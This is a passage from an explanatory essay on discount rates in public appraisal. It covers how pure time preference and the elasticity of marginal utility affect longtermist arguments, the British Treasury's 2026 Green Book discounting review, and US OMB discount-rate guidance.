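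Discounting for δ alone still favours earlier generations. Brody and Hughston object that a government with a constant discount rate could approve a project that benefits people in 200 years and reject one that brings the same benefit in 300. Expected growth can justify part of the difference when the benefit is measured in money, but when it is measured in welfare, the planner has to defend the difference as pure time preference or as an allowance for the risk that nobody will be there to benefit.

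### Which longtermist claims depend on η

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend its strong form, which holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions we face. They compare the lives saved by different ways of spending money. Spending $100 on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives. On the most cautious of their three estimates, 10¹⁴ people are still to come, and spending $100 on making advanced AI safer does as much good as saving 100 lives. They admit that no hard evidence supports this last figure.

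η plays no part in the comparison, but δ is crucial. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero δ "near-essential" and accept that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. The cautious estimate shows why. It assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years, or 100 million a year. At a δ of 0.5%, this stream has a present value of 100 million / 0.005, or 20 billion lives, which is 5,000 times smaller than the undiscounted total. The 100 lives become 0.02, slightly fewer than the bednets save. At a δ of 0.1%, they become 0.1, still four times as many.

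Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimates include the possibility that people settle other planets, and the discounted value of that future depends heavily on when settlement begins. They cite a capacity of 10¹⁹ lives a century for the Solar System. At a δ of 0.5%, a settlement of that size would be worth about 9 × 10¹⁴ lives today if it began in 2,000 years, but only about 3 × 10⁸ if it began in 5,000. Someone who gave early settlement a reasonable probability could therefore accept the economists' median δ and still reach a longtermist conclusion.

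Greaves and MacAskill write that almost all moral philosophers favor a δ of zero, but only nine of the 14 surveyed by Nesje and colleagues chose it.

Some longtermist comparisons do not depend on δ either. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord looks for choices people can agree on whatever their view of discounting. Suppose humanity faces an immediate danger that it has a 90% chance of surviving, and V is the discounted value of the future if it does. One policy raises the chance of survival to 91%, which adds 0.01V. Another makes every future year 1% better if humanity survives, which adds 0.9 × 0.01V = 0.009V. The first policy is better at any δ, because δ changes V equally for both. This works only if each policy changes the expected value of all future years by a uniform proportion, which excludes a policy whose benefits begin in a thousand years.

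η becomes important when a longtermist argument is about wealth. One proposal that Greaves and MacAskill discuss is to invest money now and spend it for the benefit of later generations. They mention Benjamin Franklin, who in 1790 set aside £1,000 for Boston, a gift that had grown to almost $5 million by 1990. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year for 200 years, an extra dollar is worth 1/20 as much to people at the end as at the beginning with η at 1, and about 1/5,300 as much with η at 2.86. A fund that hands out cash therefore looks much worse with a high η. A fund that pays to prevent a catastrophe does not, provided its money can still buy as much protection.

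η also affects how much risk to accept for the sake of growth. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. Higher consumption raises the curve, but with a high η it soon stops raising it by much, whereas extinction removes the whole area. Suppose life is barely worth living at a tenth of today's consumption, and a new technology would double consumption for ever but might immediately cause extinction. With power utility, a planner with an η of 1 would accept a risk of up to 23%. With an η of 2.86, the limit is about 1%. The limits depend on where life stops being worth living, and at half of today's consumption they would be 50% and 22%. In both cases, the planner with the higher η puts less value on making later generations richer and is less willing to risk their existence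 for it.

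## How the British Treasury's 2026 review chose its numbers

In December 2025 the British Treasury appointed Mark Freeman and Ben Groom to review the discount rate in the Green Book, the manual that departments follow when they appraise spending proposals. The rate was then 3.5%, made up of a δ of 0.5%, a wealth effect of 2% (an η of 1 times growth of 2%) and 1% for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom, who had to get a single number from conflicting evidence, delivered their review on 30 June 2026.

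The terms of reference gave Freeman and Groom full authority over the text and left the Treasury free to reject their advice. They were independent of the Treasury but had contributed to the research themselves. Both had worked on the 2014 survey of economists, and Groom had co-written the British estimates of η from taxes and two of the experiments on choices for society. With Michael Spackman, they had also written the Treasury's previous review in 2018.

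### Which evidence counted

Until 2003, the Treasury based its rate on what money would have earned if the government had left it in the private sector. Since then, according to HM Treasury, it has used a "social time preference" rate built from δ, η and growth. Freeman and Groom kept that approach, the dominant recommendation in their survey, but warned against taking the Ramsey rule too literally. They checked its result against government bond yields, the survey and other governments' guidance.

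Freeman and Groom left private impatience out of their calculation because δ in the Green Book reflects the government's view of social welfare, and how long people will wait for their own money is weak evidence of that view. Evidence on how people weigh society's future would be relevant, but they found few good estimates. They also excluded each individual's risk of dying, which had been an unspecified part of the old 1% for catastrophic risk.

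That left ethical argument and expert opinion as the main guides to δ. Freeman and Groom list only two plausible values, 0 and 0.5%, whereas HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* from February 2026 had allowed anything from 0 to 1%. CETEx argued for zero in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. Freeman and Groom kept 0.5%, which is also the median from the 2014 survey.

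### A survey of 68 people

The reviewers ran their own survey in January and February 2026 and opened it to a wide range of stakeholders. The table compares its median answers with the values the reviewers chose. The last two columns show the results of the Ramsey rule, before any allowance for disasters or project risk.

| | δ | η | Rate if growth is 1.5% | Rate if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
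| All 68 respondents | 0.5% | 1.00 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Nine invited experts | 0.10% | 1.40 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| The reviewers' choice | 0.5% | 1.25 | 2.4% | 0.5% |

The two groups differ in a similar way to the economists and philosophers discussed earlier. The invited experts gave a lower δ and a higher η, and at normal growth these differences nearly cancel out in the discount rate. The reviewers combined the higher δ with an η between the two medians, so their parameters give a higher rate than either group's.

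Nine answers give only a rough estimate of the median expert view. If the nine were a random sample of all experts, a 96% confidence interval for the median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, which could cover nearly the full range of answers. The result also depends on who was invited.

With 68 answers, the same interval runs only from about the 26th to the 43rd answer, which leaves less room for chance. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people who volunteer for a survey about the Green Book probably use it, study it or want to change it. The overall medians, 0.5% and 1, match the values already in the Green Book, and respondents may have judged those values to be right or repeated numbers they knew. The survey is therefore only weak evidence that the existing parameters are correct, though it is good evidence that users would accept them.

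### Why η rose to 1.25

Freeman and Groom put the likely range of η for Britain at 1 to 1.5, which made the existing value of 1 look low. The Green Book also used a separate figure of 1.3 to give extra weight to benefits for poorer people alive today. The reviewers thought the two parameters were similar enough to share one value and chose 1.25, the middle of the range.

They add that their survey and expert opinion both suggested a value above 1. The median of all 68 respondents was exactly 1, so the support for a higher value probably came mostly from the invited experts.

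Evidence on saving had little effect on the result. Some of it entered the review through Acland and Greenberg's meta-analysis, but that study's central value of 1.6 is above the reviewers' range, and Havranek's corrected estimates for asset holders imply 2.5 to 3.3, which is far above it. The reviewers' 1.25 is about the lowest value consistent with Havranek's evidence.

If the reviewers had set η at 2.86 and changed nothing else, the headline rate would be about 5.3% instead of 3%. With yearly compounding, as in the Green Book, £1 million a century away is worth about £5,700 today at a constant 5.3%, compared with £52,000 at 3%. The true gap would be somewhat smaller, because a planner with a higher η would also make a larger allowance for disasters.

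The reviewers' choice of 1.25 for η is reasonable for their purpose, which is to compare richer and poorer people, whether they live at the same time or at different times. The evidence from life satisfaction and domestic redistribution fits that value fairly well. Someone who wants the government to copy how households move their own spending between years will find 1.25 much too low.

### From 2.5% to 2%

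The risk-free part of the old rate was 2.5%. The reviewers' changes alter it as follows:

| Step | Risk-free rate |
|---|---|
| Old values: 0.5% + 1 × 2% | 2.5% |
| Lower growth to 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Raise η to 1.25 | 2.375% |
| Subtract 0.5% for rare disasters | 1.875% |
| Compare with other evidence and round up | 2.0% |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999. The new one broadly matches growth over the past 50 years and the long-term assumptions of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster. The allowance for rare disasters is new and happens to equal δ, so the two cancel out and the 1.875% is the wealth effect alone.

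The precision of 1.875% is misleading, as the reviewers' own ranges show:

| Parameter | Plausible values | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0 or 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| η | 1 to 1.5 | 0.75 points |
| Growth | 1% to 1.75% | 0.94 points |
| Rare disasters | −1% to 0% | 1 point |

Each row varies one parameter across its range and keeps the others at their recommended values. The rate is 0% if all four parameters take their lowest values and about 3.1% if all take their highest. £1 million a century from now would be worth £1 million today at the lower rate and £46,000 at the higher one.

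The range was so wide that the reviewers had good reason to look at other evidence. In June 2026, inflation-protected British government bonds yielded 1.7% above inflation over ten years, 2.2% over 20 and 30 years, and 2.0% over 40. The survey and much foreign guidance also pointed to about 2%.

This agreement is weaker support for the formula than it looks, because the same check would have failed not long before, when real bond yields differed substantially from the Green Book's risk-free rate. Freeman and Groom attribute that gap to special factors, including the Bank of England's bond purchases. That may be right, but it means that yields count as support when they match the formula without counting against it when they don't. To their credit, the reviewers want a persistent gap to trigger an early review, especially if real yields stay negative.

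### The extra 1% for risk

Freeman and Groom kept the 1% that the Treasury adds to the risk-free rate but changed the reason for it. It previously combined the risk of human extinction, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unstated proportions. It is now a premium for systematic risk, because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least.

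The welfare model supports a premium of only about 0.5%, even when it includes rare disasters. Market evidence supports 1.9%, given that British shares return about five percentage points more than safe assets, the average public project carries 40–50% of the market's risk, and the government can bear risk more cheaply than private investors. Survey answers were close to 1%, and foreign guidance mostly ranged from 0% to 2%. The 1% premium is therefore a compromise, and the welfare and market estimates differ by about 1.4 percentage points, nearly three times δ.

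Projects whose benefits come mainly in a disaster get the opposite adjustment. For pandemic preparedness or protection against the largest terrorist attacks, the reviewers recommend a premium of −0.5%, which gives a rate of 1.5%. A department would need the Treasury's permission to use this rate.

The Treasury could also allow a project its own risk premium, if the department shows that this is practical, proportionate and based on evidence.

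The reviewers count effects on health, the environment or particular regions in the estimated benefits rather than adjusting the discount rate for them. Health previously had its own rate of 1.5% because the wealth effect was thought not to apply to it. The reviewers would instead convert health into money, let its value rise as people get richer, and discount it like everything else. If the value rises by 2% a year and the rate is 3%, a year of good health 30 years away counts for 75% of one today, compared with 64% under the old health rate. If a department forgets to raise the value, that future year counts for 41%.

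### The declining schedule

The reviewers also recommend lower rates for later years, because growth may fall and stay lower. Survey respondents expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. The rates in the table are forward rates, which means each applies only to the years in its own column, so discounting a benefit in year 100 uses three of them.

| | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 |
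|---|---|---|---|
| Old schedule | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Recommended, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Recommended, protection against disasters | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% |

For £1 million at four dates, the three schedules give these present values:

| Years ahead | Old schedule | Recommended, standard | Recommended, disaster protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £356,000 | £412,000 | £640,000 |
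| 75 | £94,200 | £136,000 | £409,000 |
| 100 | £50,800 | £77,800 | £339,000 |
| 125 | £27,400 | £44,600 | £281,000 |

For benefits a century away, the recommended standard rates raise present values by about half. Classifying a project as disaster protection multiplies them by more than four again. The boundary between the two categories may therefore matter more than any of the arguments about δ, and a department with a very long-term project has a strong incentive to describe it as disaster protection.

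### Beyond 125 years

Since 2018 the Treasury has left effects more than 125 years away out of present values. This matters little for a benefit that stays the same every year for ever. Even if the recommended 2.25% rate continued indefinitely, only about 5% of its present value would come from beyond the limit. But the limit could exclude most of the harm from nuclear waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years.

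Freeman and Groom recommend replacing the discount rate with explicit welfare analysis at these horizons and for projects large enough to change the economy's growth. They reason that errors in the rate compound. A rate that is a quarter of a percentage point too high lowers a present value by about 22% over one century and 71% over five centuries. An explicit analysis would describe who gains and loses in several possible futures, how rich those people are, and whether they can replace what they lose.

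Adding up welfare directly would deal better with projects that are too large for the Ramsey rule, and the result would not depend on a single growth forecast. To compare people in 2100 and 2300, the analyst would still have to choose η, which sets how much less a pound is worth to richer people, and δ, which sets whether later people count for less. With a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1.25 and the same growth scenarios, the result for a small project would be the same as before, but readers could see the assumptions behind it if the analyst showed them.

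### Should appraisals stop testing δ = 0?

Under the old guidance, analysts of very long-term projects repeated their calculation with δ set to zero. Freeman and Groom would end this practice because they think a present value should express the Treasury's single best judgement of social welfare, so there should be one rate for each level of risk and each date. For projects that affect later generations, analysts would also report the undiscounted benefits for each year, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

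Dropping the test for most projects is reasonable, because the test makes little difference over 20 years and a department might quote whichever result suits it. Testing only δ is also odd when growth, η and the risk of disaster each affect the rate more.

For projects that last a century, the advice is less convincing. The reviewers themselves call zero plausible, and undiscounted figures do not show what follows from it. Take a project that costs £100,000 and yields £1 million in 100 years:

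- On the recommended schedule, the benefit is worth £77,800, so the project fails.
- With δ at zero and everything else unchanged, it is worth about £127,000, so the project passes.
- Without any discounting, it is £1 million.

A minister would see the first and third figures but not the second, which is the one that matters to somebody who rejects pure time preference but accepts that future people will probably be richer. The undiscounted figure also removes the wealth effect, so almost any long-term project looks good. The IFoA, the actuaries' professional body, also thought the review left questions about how to weigh effects on different generations (*Shaping the future under uncertainty*).

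A better rule would keep the test for long projects and extend it to η and growth. The Treasury could still name one official rate, and the analyst would only have to say whether the decision changes under other values the reviewers consider plausible.

### What the Treasury did

On 4 September 2026 the Treasury said it would lower the discount rate as part of its plans to increase investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) dates the full response to 28 October.

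The headline rate is now 3%, and the Treasury will review it every five years. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They did not accept the other three.

The new headline rate reveals little about δ and η. If the Treasury had kept its old parameters and only lowered growth from 2% to 1.5%, it would also have arrived at 3%:

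0.5% + 1 × 1.5% + 1% = 3%

The higher η raised the rate by 0.375 percentage points, the allowance for disasters lowered it by 0.5, and rounding added back the remaining 0.125. The old and new parameters would give different rates if growth changed. With no growth, the old parameters would give 1.5%, making £1 million a century away worth £226,000 today, while the reviewers' parameters would give 1%, making it worth £370,000.

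### Guidance in the United States

US federal agencies base their discount rates on market returns instead of choosing δ and η separately. From 2003, they assessed regulations at both 3%, which approximated the return on government bonds, and 7%, which approximated the pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' economic analysis, replaced both rates with a default of 2%, derived from 30 years of real bond yields. An executive order in January 2025 required OMB to revoke the 2023 guidance and reinstate the 2003 version.

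OMB also publishes separate rates for narrower decisions, such as whether to lease or buy, and updates them every year. *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness, Lease Purchase, and Related Analyses* (2026) contains the 2026 rates.

OMB's 2023 default of 2% matched the risk-free rate that Freeman and Groom later recommended, although OMB reached it without choosing a δ or an η. The return to the older guidance changes present values much more than anything in the British review does. At a constant rate, $1 million a century from now is worth $138,000 today at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and about $1,150 at 7%.
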